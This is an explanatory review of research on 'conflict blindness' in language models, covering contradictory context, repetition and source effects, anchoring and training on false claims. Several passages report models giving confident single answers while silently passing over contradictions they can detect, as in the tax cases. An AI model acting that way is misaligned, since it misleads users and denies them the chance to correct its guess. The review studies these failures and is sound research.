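*Conflict Blindness*, a set of lecture slides by Kurfalı and Östling, defines conflict blindness as giving a single answer from incompatible evidence without making the conflict visible. It differs from hallucination, in which a model invents something that nothing in the context supports. If a chat gives a wedding date as both 14 June and 21 June, a reply that says 3 July is a hallucination, while a reply that says 14 June without mentioning the other date shows conflict blindness. The second error is harder to spot because a user who checks the message giving that date will find that it agrees with the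 reply. Ordinary documents contain such conflicts too. The slides cite an estimate by Semnani and colleagues (2025) that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict other information there.

### Three capitals of Xaltruvia

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (2025), Kurfalı and Östling planted three incompatible answers to the same question in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. One question asks for the capital of Xaltruvia, and the text names Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith in different places. The country and its cities are invented, so a model can't know the answer from training. No answer is right, and a careful reader would point out the contradiction.

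The researchers varied how often each statement appeared (once, twice or five times), the order of the statements, their positions in the document and the distance between them. They also varied the subject of the question and whether the surrounding article was on a related topic, which produced 1,764 versions. They chose most of these variations to test which name a model prefers, but the replies also show how often it mentioned more than one name.

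Across ten models, 82.6% of replies gave one name, 14.2% gave several, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Gemma-2-9B gave a single name in 98.2% of its replies, and Qwen2.5-32B did so in 64.6%.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The prompt ended with "Answer:", which encourages a short reply. The Qwen models tested also appear to be base models, which have not been trained to act as chat assistants. Most importantly, the average leaves out GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two strongest models tried. In a pilot with the first 50 documents, both consistently detected the contradiction and usually refused to commit to one name. Kurfalı and Östling then dropped them from the full experiment because the models behaved so uniformly and the budget was limited.

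### One sentence in the prompt

In a follow-up study, *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), Östling and Kurfalı tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2, on collections of news articles in Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish. One article might name John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of a band called Cinderfax, while another names John Quellman. Most collections mixed two languages, so the researchers could measure whether a model favours sources in one of them. On a first reading, the results suggest that newer models are worse at reporting contradictions.

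GPT-5.2 named both singers (or both editors or both chairmen, in other versions) in none of 2,400 replies about 1,000-word collections of articles and in 13 of 2,400 replies about 25,000-word collections. No model did so in more than 23 replies at either length, and the results were similar when all the articles were in the same language.

However, each question came with the instruction "Answer with only the full name." A model that follows this instruction can't say that the articles disagree. When Östling and Kurfalı removed it and repeated the test with short collections, GPT-5.2 named both people in 1,113 of 3,000 replies, up from 2, so the instruction explains much of its earlier failure to report the contradiction. GPT-5-nano's count rose from 1 to 367.

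Even so, 63% of GPT-5.2's replies gave a single name when it was free to give two. Longer texts also seem to make two-name replies rarer, since GPT-5-nano named both people in only 12 of 3,000 replies about collections of 25,000 words. The researchers ran the reasoning models at their lowest effort setting and caution that the results may not hold at the highest. For comparison, they cite a 2025 experiment by Lovering and colleagues in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them.

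### Filing jointly and separately

*Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between solving a problem and checking it. It starts with 91 short cases from a test of US tax law. In one, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob had no income, and the couple file separately. Alice owes $6,621.

The researchers then made 78 versions of the cases that lack a necessary number, such as Alice's income, and another 108 with an added sentence that contradicts a stated fact about marriage, filing status or dependants. Alice's case now states that she and Bob file jointly in 2017 and, elsewhere, that they file separately, though a couple can't do both in the same year.

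Each model received the relevant law and had to return a dollar amount, or null if the facts didn't determine one. In a separate call, the same model received the same material and had to judge whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, answering "none" (no defect), "missing" or "contradiction". GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 for the contradictory version of Alice's case, but when asked to check that version, it reported a contradiction and named the two statements about filing.

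The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs. An amount counts as right if it is within 10% of the correct one.

| Model | Clean cases: right | Contradictory cases: returned null | Contradictory cases: returned the clean-case answer | Contradictory cases: reported when checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 1.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 14.8 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 4.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 |
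| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 7.4 | 22.5 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 77.2 |

The four accurate models abstained on at most 15% of the contradictory cases and returned the clean-case answer in 63% to 76%, but when asked to check, they reported 75% to 83% of the same contradictions. They could find most of these contradictions, but either didn't do so or didn't show it while solving the cases.

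GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without step-by-step reasoning and had to reply with a single number, which left them little room for arithmetic and makes their results while solving hard to interpret. Claude returned null for 43.2% of the contradictory cases, but also for 16.5% of the clean ones.

Sadowski and Chudziak contrast contradictions with missing facts, where the models returned null in 27% to 92% of cases. The difference is real, although Qwen3.7-Plus, which had the lowest rate, returned $0 in 47% of the cases with a missing fact. They also stress that models almost never gave the clean-case answer when a fact was missing. That is weaker evidence of caution, because nobody can calculate $6,621 without knowing Alice's income. The comparison also involves different kinds of fact, since the missing facts are all numbers and the contradictory ones are all categories.

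The answer format is a more serious confound. In a chat, a model could reply that Alice owes $6,621 if she files separately and then point out that the facts also mention joint filing. In this test it could return only a number or null, so a model that missed the conflict and a model that assumed one sentence was a mistake would both return $6,621. The format doesn't fully account for these answers, because the instructions allowed null when the facts didn't settle the amount. But the checking call also included a hint, since it listed "contradiction" as a possible answer. The gap between solving and checking is therefore probably larger here than it would be in free text. Sadowski and Chudziak chose the format to imitate software that passes the number straight to the next step, and the result applies directly to that use.

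### The cost of a second look

The researchers turned the check into a "contradiction gate". The model solves the case and checks it in separate calls, and a program replaces the answer with null if the check reports a contradiction. The gate raised abstention on contradictory cases to 70–83% for all six models. For the four accurate models, the share of contradictory cases that still got the clean-case answer fell to 11–15%.

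The gate costs one extra call, plus the right answers it discards when the check reports a contradiction in a clean case. Accuracy on clean cases fell by 5.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 4.0 for Kimi K2.5, 0.4 for Qwen3.7-Plus and nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common contradictions are. Let *g* be the gain in abstention on contradictory cases and *c* the loss of accuracy on clean ones. If stopping one contradictory case is worth as much as keeping one right answer, the gate pays off when the share of contradictory cases exceeds

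$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

For GPT-5 mini, *g* is 77.2 − 1.2 = 76.0 and *c* is 5.1, so the threshold is about 6%, compared with about 5% for Kimi K2.5. A wrong tax bill usually does more harm than an unnecessary question, which would lower both thresholds.

The check works only as a detector of contradictions. On clean cases it answered "missing" 80% of the time, because the short descriptions leave out details such as age and deductions that a strict reader could demand. A gate that also acted on that answer would have blocked most of the valid cases. Solving the same case three times and abstaining when the answers differ was no substitute, since it caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. (Most of the models ran on settings that make repeated answers nearly identical, so this comparison is somewhat unfair to repetition.)

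The models also reported some types of conflict more often than others. The accurate models reported 95% to 97% of the conflicts about filing status, 78% to 83% of those about marriage, and 30% to 59% of those about dependants. Some of the conflicts about dependants may not be contradictions, because a taxpayer can have a child and no dependants. A child counts as a dependant only if it meets conditions such as age and financial support.

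### Conflicting requests

Models show a similar gap with conflicting instructions. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible personas to adopt. When asked whether the personas were compatible, models called them incompatible in 33% of responses and mentioned some tension in another 63%. In ordinary replies, they called the personas incompatible 7% of the time, mentioned a tension 43% of the time, and mentioned neither 50% of the time. Asking about compatibility invites doubts, so the drop in explicit statements of incompatibility, from 33% to 7%, is better evidence of the gap than the drop in mentions of any conflict, from 96% to 50%. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemini Flash-Lite was the most likely to raise the conflict unasked.

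Asking a model to look for contradictions helps less when it has to infer the conflict. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) studied requests that clash with a user's earlier requirements without openly revising them. In their example, a user asks for a trip plan for his wife and kids, then requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. They built their test from WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models, and ran it on 16 models.

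On average, the models recognised 19.8% of these conflicts in their ordinary replies. When the researchers asked them to label each message as normal dialogue, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict, they identified 25.0%. Kimi K2.6 improved from 31.7% to 53.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 28.3% to 40.0%, but GPT-5.5 fell from 30.0% to 11.7%. The models labelled most of the conflicts they missed as normal dialogue, so, unlike in the tax cases, they seem mainly to have failed to notice the problem. Each model's scores are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests there were about 60 conflicts, so small differences between models mean little.

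Training can apparently reduce this problem. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 2,487 artificial examples, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on their full test.

### A contradiction at the end of a chain

Some contradictions appear only when a reader combines several statements. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid gave 16 open-weight models a chain of five rules, from "if X0 then X1" to "if X4 then X5", with random strings as the variable names and at least one irrelevant rule. They told the models that X0 is true and asked whether X5 is true. They also told them that X2 is false, either before or after the rules. To notice the conflict, a model has to infer from X0 and the first two rules that X2 is true.

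Most of the models handled 128 steps without errors when there was no contradiction, so following a chain was not the difficulty. The expected answer to the contradictory version was "Indeterminate". Of the seven models without special training in reasoning, six never gave that answer and Mistral Small 3.2 gave it once in 320 attempts. These seven models usually answered "True". The nine reasoning models gave the expected answer in 7.5% to 72.5% of attempts.

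The position of the contradiction mattered for some models. These are the percentages of expected answers, mostly from 20 attempts each:

| Reasoning model | Contradiction before the rules | Contradiction after the rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55 | 90 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 50 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25 | 60 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75 | 70 |

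Four of the small models did much better when the contradiction came last, close to the question. But DeepSeek-R1 14B and a version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus did better when it came first, so the results don't support a general rule about position.

The prompt makes all these scores hard to interpret. It allowed the answers "True", "False" and "Indeterminate" but not "inconsistent", and it included no instruction to choose "Indeterminate" if the rules conflicted. A model could notice the conflict and still answer "True", because the rules do lead from X0 to X5. That answer is also defensible in classical logic, where contradictory premises imply every statement. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the replies may reflect how a model understands the labels.

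A model could also give the expected answer without noticing the contradiction. If it accepts that X2 is false, the chain no longer determines whether X5 is true, so "Indeterminate" seems right. The scores therefore don't measure how often models detect a contradiction, though they show that many models continue along a chain after reading that one of its links is false. The models also had very different output limits, with at most 128 tokens for those without reasoning training and up to 8,192 for most of the others.

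### Choosing a side and saying so

Kurfalı and Östling's slides list three possible causes of conflict blindness. A model might never represent the conflict, it might represent the conflict and then lose it, or something else, such as the repetition of one claim, might override it. A model's outputs alone don't show which cause applies.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, examined the internals of Qwen 0.8B, a very small model. They gave it two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the release of the first Pokémon game, and instructed it to describe any disagreement before answering. Only 35.3% of its 1,500 replies mentioned the conflict, and 22.4% also did not choose a side.

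The researchers averaged the model's hidden states separately for replies that followed the first document ($\mu_1$) and the second ($\mu_2$). The difference between the averages gives a direction:

$$\hat v = \frac{\mu_2-\mu_1}{\lVert \mu_2-\mu_1\rVert}$$

The further a new hidden state lies along this direction, the more likely the reply is to follow the second document. Given a random reply of each kind, this measure ranks the two correctly 99.4% of the time. The direction also affects which document the model follows. On 200 test prompts, the model followed the second document in 51.5% of replies. Pushing the hidden states along the direction raised this to 74.7% of the replies that chose a side, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing them in a random direction had almost no effect.

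The clearest sign of whether the model would *mention* the conflict came from a later layer and an earlier moment, just before the reply began. In 109 cases where the model had ignored the instruction, Assefa and Cho shifted its hidden states towards disclosure and away from one-sided answers. The model then mentioned the conflict in 46 of them.

Choosing a source and reporting the conflict therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least in this model. This is evidence, though not decisive, against the idea that the model never detects the conflict. Both documents were still in the context, so the steering itself may have made the model compare them. A second small model, Gemma 3 1B, showed a similar separation, but the researchers didn't report steering whether it disclosed the conflict.

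### The project that changed its name

The pilot with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shows that some models raise a conflict without being asked. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) describes another case, a long chat in which a system message gave GPT-4o 12 facts and rules to remember, including the project name AlphaStarFish. Each user message then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the researchers stopped at turn 142, and a DeepSeek model had them right after 200 turns.

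When the user wrote, "Actually, let's change the project name to BetaFish," GPT-4o pointed out that the original name was AlphaStarFish and asked for clarification.

This is a single anecdote, and Ma and Liu don't report how often either model responded this way. The user's wording reads as an update, which a helpful assistant would normally accept. GPT-4o had some reason to ask, because the original name came from a system message, which outranks the user under OpenAI's rules. GPT-4o also often restated the important facts in its summaries, so the original name was never far back in the chat and was easy to remember. The exchange shows that a model can question a change unprompted, but it is weak evidence that the model would report a real contradiction.

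### When silence is reasonable

People don't report every apparent contradiction either. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, give the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. The two statements make sense together if she buys it for her co-workers. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to cooperate, and under the principle of charity they should look for a reading on which the speaker makes sense. Some US courts similarly prefer interpretations of a statute under which all its provisions can stand.

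People often disagree about whether two sentences contradict each other. Chan and colleagues used 275 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, for which "contradiction" was the most common label. On average, 62% of people chose that label, and no pair got all 100 votes. In one pair, one sentence states that the National Football League semifinals are set, and the other states that "they" couldn't disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy people saw a contradiction, but the organisers might have fixed the dates and promised to keep them secret. The researchers chose these pairs because people disagreed about them, so ordinary contradictions are probably clearer.

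Several of the tests above contain conflicts that could have an innocent explanation. A newspaper can have two editors, and parents on a family trip can hire a babysitter for the jazz show. It seems reasonable for a model not to mention a conflict when such an explanation is likely and little depends on it. Not mentioning the conflict is much harder to defend for Alice's taxes, because a couple cannot ordinarily file both ways and the amount depends on which statement is true.

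Models are also not very good at finding these explanations. Chan and colleagues asked 13 models to reconcile pairs of sentences. A judge model counted an explanation as successful if it was consistent with the first sentence and made the second likely. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about 62% of cases, with or without reasoning, and Qwen3.5-0.8B in 11% without reasoning and 16% with it. Longer reasoning was associated with worse results, and doubling the output length with 44% lower odds of success, after accounting for the model and the difficulty of the pair. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, but about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

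When a model reconciles two conflicting statements without telling the user, it relies on a guess that may well be poor, and the user has no chance to correct it.

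## Which of two conflicting claims wins: repetition, order and source

When a model answers from conflicting statements without mentioning the conflict, it still favours one of them. Its choice can depend on how often a claim appears, where it appears and which source it comes from. These can be good reasons to prefer a claim. For example, agreement between independent witnesses is evidence, and a later message may well replace an earlier one. Judging the model's choice therefore requires a standard for how much repetition, order and source should each count.

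### What repetition should count for

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true before anyone reports it, so its odds are 1 to 9. A source then reports it, and sources of this kind are three times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds by 3. With *n* independent sources, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^{\,n}$$

One source brings the odds that the claim is true to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. Three independent sources bring them to 27 to 9, a 75% chance. But if two of the three reports copy the first, they would contain the claim whether or not it was true, so they multiply the odds by 1 and the chance stays at 25%.

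A model shows a **repetition effect** if it gives a claim more weight because the claim is repeated, without new independent evidence. Repetition happens easily in chats, because a model that goes along with a claim, such as the one about antibiotics, repeats it in its replies without adding a source.

Many reports are only partly independent, such as articles by two reporters who interviewed the same witness. Figures in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) imply that three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time, should raise the probability of a claim from 50% to 86% if their errors are independent, to 74% if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and to only 65% if they always err together.

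A reader can't always tell whether reports are copies or come from independent sources. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule based only on the reports can be right in both cases, because the reports may be identical. In the example above, a compromise of 50% would be 25 points off either way. It's therefore fair to fault a model for counting copies as separate evidence only if the text indicates that they are copies.

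### Three reprints of one report

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested four models with false claims about invented people. The models read news reports from invented outlets and had to answer whether each claim was true. With no report, they accepted at most 1% of the claims. These are the percentages they accepted with different kinds of evidence, out of 80 claims:

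| Evidence | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
| Three different wordings | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |
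| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the 25% and 75% in the odds example, because a model that became slightly more confident in every claim, from 45% to 55%, would go from accepting none to accepting all. The first and fourth rows should still match, since three reprints of one wire story should have the same effect as one report.

No model accepted claims at the same rate with three labelled reprints as with one report. Llama and phi4 accepted far more with the reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none with the reprints, and it also rejected every *true* claim about invented people when the note labelling them was present. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story rather than as information about the number of sources.

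Without a note, Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from 64% to 76% was small enough to be chance, but the model accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Identical wording is a reasonable clue to copying, but a language model can easily remove it by rewording an article in seconds. Metales and colleagues found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 real news articles, and their software missed every test article that a language model had reworded.

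Repeating a claim more often didn't always make models more likely to accept it. Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models give much less weight to exact repetitions, and *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) found that repeating an assertion changes some answers almost at once and others never. Background knowledge also limits the effect of repetition. When the claims contradicted that knowledge, three copies raised acceptance from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

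### A government agency against a social media account

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) compared the effects of repetition and source quality. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about the same fictional person, building or company. The tables differed in one detail, such as nationality, and the models had to choose between the two values. The tables named invented sources, such as a civil registry, a local newspaper, a private person or a social media account.

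To separate the influence of the source from everything else, the researchers also asked each question without naming sources and calculated the change in the probability of an answer *A*:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

Every pair appeared in both orders. All the models preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also did better.

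Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media claim extra support in three ways. On average, this moved the models towards it by the following amounts:

| Support for the social media claim | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One account, with the same table twice | 30.0 |

The results in the last two rows are nearly the opposite of what the odds example would justify. A second account might be new evidence, but it had little effect unless the table also appeared again. Repeating the table from the same account adds no evidence, yet it was enough to make all 13 models prefer the social media claim to the government's. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which the shares of attention given to each mention of a value add up, though this experiment measured only the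 models' answers.

The researchers also tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took a small model, Gemma-3-4B, and trained a copy of it (*s*, the student) to answer as the original (*t*, the teacher) does when no table is repeated. With *U* for a prompt without repetition and *R* for the same prompt with one table repeated, the training minimises

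$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\, D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(U)\big) + 0.8\, D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(R)\big)$$

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term preserves the original preferences, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in conflicts between a government source and a table without a source, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model retained 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. It had trained only on newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source.

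The training examples included repeated tables but no independent confirmation, so the student model may also have learned to ignore corroboration that deserves weight. The models in these experiments had to choose without reasoning first.

### Paraphrases against separate documents

Exact copies are fairly easy to recognise, but a paraphrased argument is harder to identify as a repeat. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 passages from the web. For 200 questions, Naphade gave models up to ten passages that argued against their initial answer. The passages were either different documents or paraphrases of a single document.

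| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases | Passages needed: different documents | Passages needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Naphade concludes that models give more weight to redundant evidence than to independent evidence. The last two columns complicate this conclusion. When different documents changed an answer, they did so sooner than paraphrases did. Paraphrases became more effective than different documents only as the passages accumulated.

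The quality of the text may also explain part of the gap. A version of GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while about three-quarters of the web passages were rated "weak". Ten clear versions of one argument might beat ten uneven web passages even if the model gives repetition itself no weight. The number of paraphrases needed is better evidence of a repetition effect. If only the argument mattered, one version would have been enough, but the average number needed was between 1.67 and 2.24.

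When the models started with one passage supporting each side, they changed their answers less often and paraphrases had less influence. In this setup, different documents had more effect than paraphrases on Llama-3.1-70B, though this didn't hold consistently for the smaller models. A chat that still contains the evidence against a claim may therefore be somewhat safer than one that contains only repetitions of the claim.

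Asking the model what influenced its answer is unlikely to reveal the problem. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model picked the right passage for 26% of questions, from about nine passages per question.

### Newer models with the arithmetic spelled out

All the models in these three studies are from 2025 or earlier. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on small probability problems. Each problem had two sources with three reports each. The prompt specified how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on one another, so the right answer could be calculated.

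The researchers compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers when told to count each source only once. When the reports erred independently, Opus 5.5 and Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly in all 744 problems, and it made their answers worse. The mean squared distance from the right probability rose by 0.044, equivalent to an error of about 21 percentage points. Counting each source only once would produce almost exactly this error, so the models must have been very nearly right without the instruction.

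Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, also did worse with the instruction when the reports erred independently, but it did better when they were exact copies. The improvement of 0.0302 means its answers about copies without the instruction were off by at least 17 points on the same measure. "Count each source once" therefore helps a model that double counts copies, but it is bad advice if the model already weighs them correctly or the reports contain some independent information.

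These results show that the best current models can discount dependent reports when the prompt describes the dependence in numbers. An ordinary chat contains no such description, and even recognising that two reports share an origin may not be enough. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that identify two medical reports as coming from the same trial but still treat the second as independent support.

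### Judged truth or ratings in general

Psychologists have known since a 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino that people rate statements as more likely to be true if they have encountered them before, which is called the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Familiarity can also make people like things more, which is called the mere exposure effect. If repeating a claim raises a model's ratings of it on every scale, a higher truth rating is weak evidence that the claim has become more convincing to the model.

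Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tried to distinguish the two. A model played a social media user and reacted to five feeds of four posts, one of which appeared in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment. The table gives the average difference between repeated and new statements:

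| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect and Qwen a mere exposure effect. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and a very small effect on Llama's. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues found that repetition raised only the truth ratings of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, but that pattern evidently doesn't hold for language models in general.

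Three problems weaken the conclusion about Gemma. For statements that would get a neutral rating of 4 if new, Bouleimen and colleagues estimated that Gemma's importance ratings rose about as much as its truth ratings (0.88 and 0.87 at the higher of two randomness settings). The experiment also compared five appearances with none, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from that of reading a statement once. Finally, the models had commented on or shared some of the posts, which may have led them to give ratings that agreed with those reactions.

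### False claims in the training data

A false claim in a chat affects only that chat, where the model can still read it alongside any evidence against it. If a model learns the claim in training, however, its weights change, and the claim can appear in any later conversation without the document it came from.

TruthfulQA, published by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2021, was an early test of whether language models repeat popular errors. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write. Those models are obsolete, but newer ones can still learn popular errors from text.

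Labelling a claim as false may not stop a model from absorbing it. A May 2026 preprint on "negation neglect" reported this effect in models trained on documents marked as false. Within a context window, by contrast, a model can read the label and the claim together when it answers.

It's less clear how much repetition adds in training. Metales and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a simulated stream of news in which each lie came with ten copies. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it learned from every report and 83% when it learned only from the first, a difference that could be due to chance. But training kept replaying claims the model had already accepted, so it could train more than once even on a claim learned from one report. Metales and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Churina and colleagues in which models changed their answers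 much more often as the share of false claims in their training text rose.

Filtering out copies before a judge model decided what the student should learn gave partial protection. With phi4 as the judge, the share of copied lies accepted fell from 57% to 33%. This version of the filter had no effect on reworded copies.

### An irrelevant number

Order can matter as well as repetition. The best-known example is anchoring, in which an earlier, irrelevant number shifts an answer towards that number. Tversky and Kahneman described this in people in 1974, and language models show it too.

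In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine before each of 100 factual questions. The sentence contained a low number, a high number or, as a control, a string of Xs. For a question whose answer was 27 days, the numbers were 15 and 49. The models chose each answer from nine values.

All four models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, shifted their estimates towards the number. The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose average estimate moved down by 14% of the range of options after low numbers and up by 20% after high ones. For the 27-day question, that would be about five days down or seven days up. Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they weren't, whether or not their own answers were right.

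To find where in the model the anchor takes effect, they measured the gap between the model's scores (logits) for the correct option and for the option that matches the anchor:

$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor})$$

They then ranked the model's internal connections by their estimated influence on *m*. To test a set of connections, they kept that set's activity from the run without the anchor and replaced all other activity with that from the run with the anchor. If *m* returned to its original value, the set carried the effect. On a scale where 1 is best, sets of connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, while sets of whole components scored between 0.60 and 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components rather than on a few "biased" components.

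Low and high numbers shared about two-thirds of their most influential 5% of connections, and connections chosen for one worked nearly as well for the other. Training a model to follow instructions changed which connections mattered most, so a fix developed for one version might fail in the next.

However, the nine options always included the anchor, so a model could favour it because the number had just appeared in the text. That would be closer to copying than to a biased estimate. The anchor was also always at the start, so the experiment doesn't show that an early number has more influence than a late one.

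### Does the transformer's design favour what comes first?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that it must. Their argument starts from causal masking, the restriction that Chattaraj and Raj suspected of helping models recall first values: each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Wu and colleagues measure the advantage this gives to early tokens by adding up all the attention *A* that the token at position *j* receives from itself and the tokens after it, over all *L* layers:

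$$\Phi(j)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=j}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[A^{(\ell)}_{ij}\big]$$

If each of four tokens in a single layer divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, the first token receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08, and the last receives 1/4.

Wu and colleagues start from modest assumptions: attention is never negative and at least one token attends to an earlier one, no token attends to a later one, and the output depends on both the content and the position of tokens. Under these assumptions, they prove that primacy bias (an advantage for early information) is unavoidable, that an irrelevant anchor always has some influence, and that removing order effects exactly is impractical.

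The first theorem relies on the claim that Φ always falls from one position to the next, which doesn't follow from the assumptions. The proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared. Suppose that in a text of three tokens, the third attends only to the second, and the first two attend only to themselves. The second token then receives total attention of 2, and the first receives 1. Real attention weights are never exactly zero, but they can come arbitrarily close. The first token always receives at least as much attention as the last, partly because it can attend only to itself.

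A bigger problem is that Wu and colleagues define primacy bias as any difference between a model's answer to a text and its answer to the same text in reverse order. By that definition, a model that always based its answer on the *last* statement would have a primacy bias. The theorem establishes only that a model whose output depends on order will sometimes give different answers to different orders, which is close to one of the assumptions. Some dependence on order is also necessary, because a model without it couldn't determine whether the wedding had moved from 14 to 21 June or the other way round.

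The second theorem includes an estimate that an anchor contributes at least 3.2 nats (units of information, like bits) to a typical model's answer. This can't be a true minimum, because an anchor with two possible values, as in the experiment that tested the theory, can carry at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The third theorem is right about one method, averaging a model's answers over every possible order. With ten documents, that takes 10! = 3,628,800 runs. But two conflicting claims need only two runs, one in each order, and Schuster and colleagues did both.

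Wu and colleagues found an advantage for early information when they tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. They placed an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences before a question, and the later the number appeared, the less it influenced the answer. But those models are several generations old, and a result about irrelevant numbers may not hold for two competing claims.

### Recency, and what it does to the argument

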